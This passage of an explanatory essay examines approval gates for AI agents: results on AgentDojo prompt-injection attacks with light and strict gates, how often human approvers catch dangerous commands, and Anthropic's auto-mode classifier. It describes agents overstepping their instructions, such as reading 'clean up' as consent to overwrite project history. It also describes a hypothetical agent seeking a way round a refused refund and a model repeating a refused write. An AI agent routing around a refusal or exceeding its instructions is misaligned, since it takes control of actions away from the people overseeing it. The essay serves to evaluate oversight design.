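With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the gate blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions for A and 1.4 for B. A and B produce the same logs without the gate, so no one can work out from those logs which figure applies. In the shop, when a refund is refused, A might accept the refusal while B might look for a way to pay the customer a goodwill credit.

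Ray also reran a small model on AgentDojo with two gates that blocked calls a judge model considered risky.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

In the office tasks, the strict gate cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack succeeded without a gate.

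In a second run, Ray compared the same 389 episodes with and without each gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was present. The light gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Some of these new attacks may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks on the ungated agent in these episodes also changed between runs, from 45 to 38. Ray's claim that the new attacks directly prove that blocking changed the agent's course therefore seems too strong. The mathematical result doesn't depend on these attacks.

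Models also react differently to the same refusal. In the LangChain tasks where an authorised way forward remained, Santos-Grueiro found that Qwen repeated the refused write and completed three of five tasks. The other four models usually reread the data first, and each completed four or five of six. To learn how a gate will affect its agent's work, the shop has to run the agent with the gate switched on, and repeat the trial when it changes the model.

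### Do approvers read what they approve?

The best recent evidence on human approvers comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates alone don't show that users approved without reading, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

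Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 910 testers approved it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people.

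The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. The company also published the results to support a product that replaces these requests with an automatic check. But even if people caught three times as large a share of the dangerous commands on their own systems, they would still miss more than half.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval request, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. For these users, an approval gate can work correctly and still release nearly every action immediately.

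Asking for approval less often, and on larger decisions, may help. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of single commands. They may have read the plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic's own answer is auto mode, in which a model decides in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

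After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A payment that the shop can't easily recover is more like one of those changes than a routine shell command.
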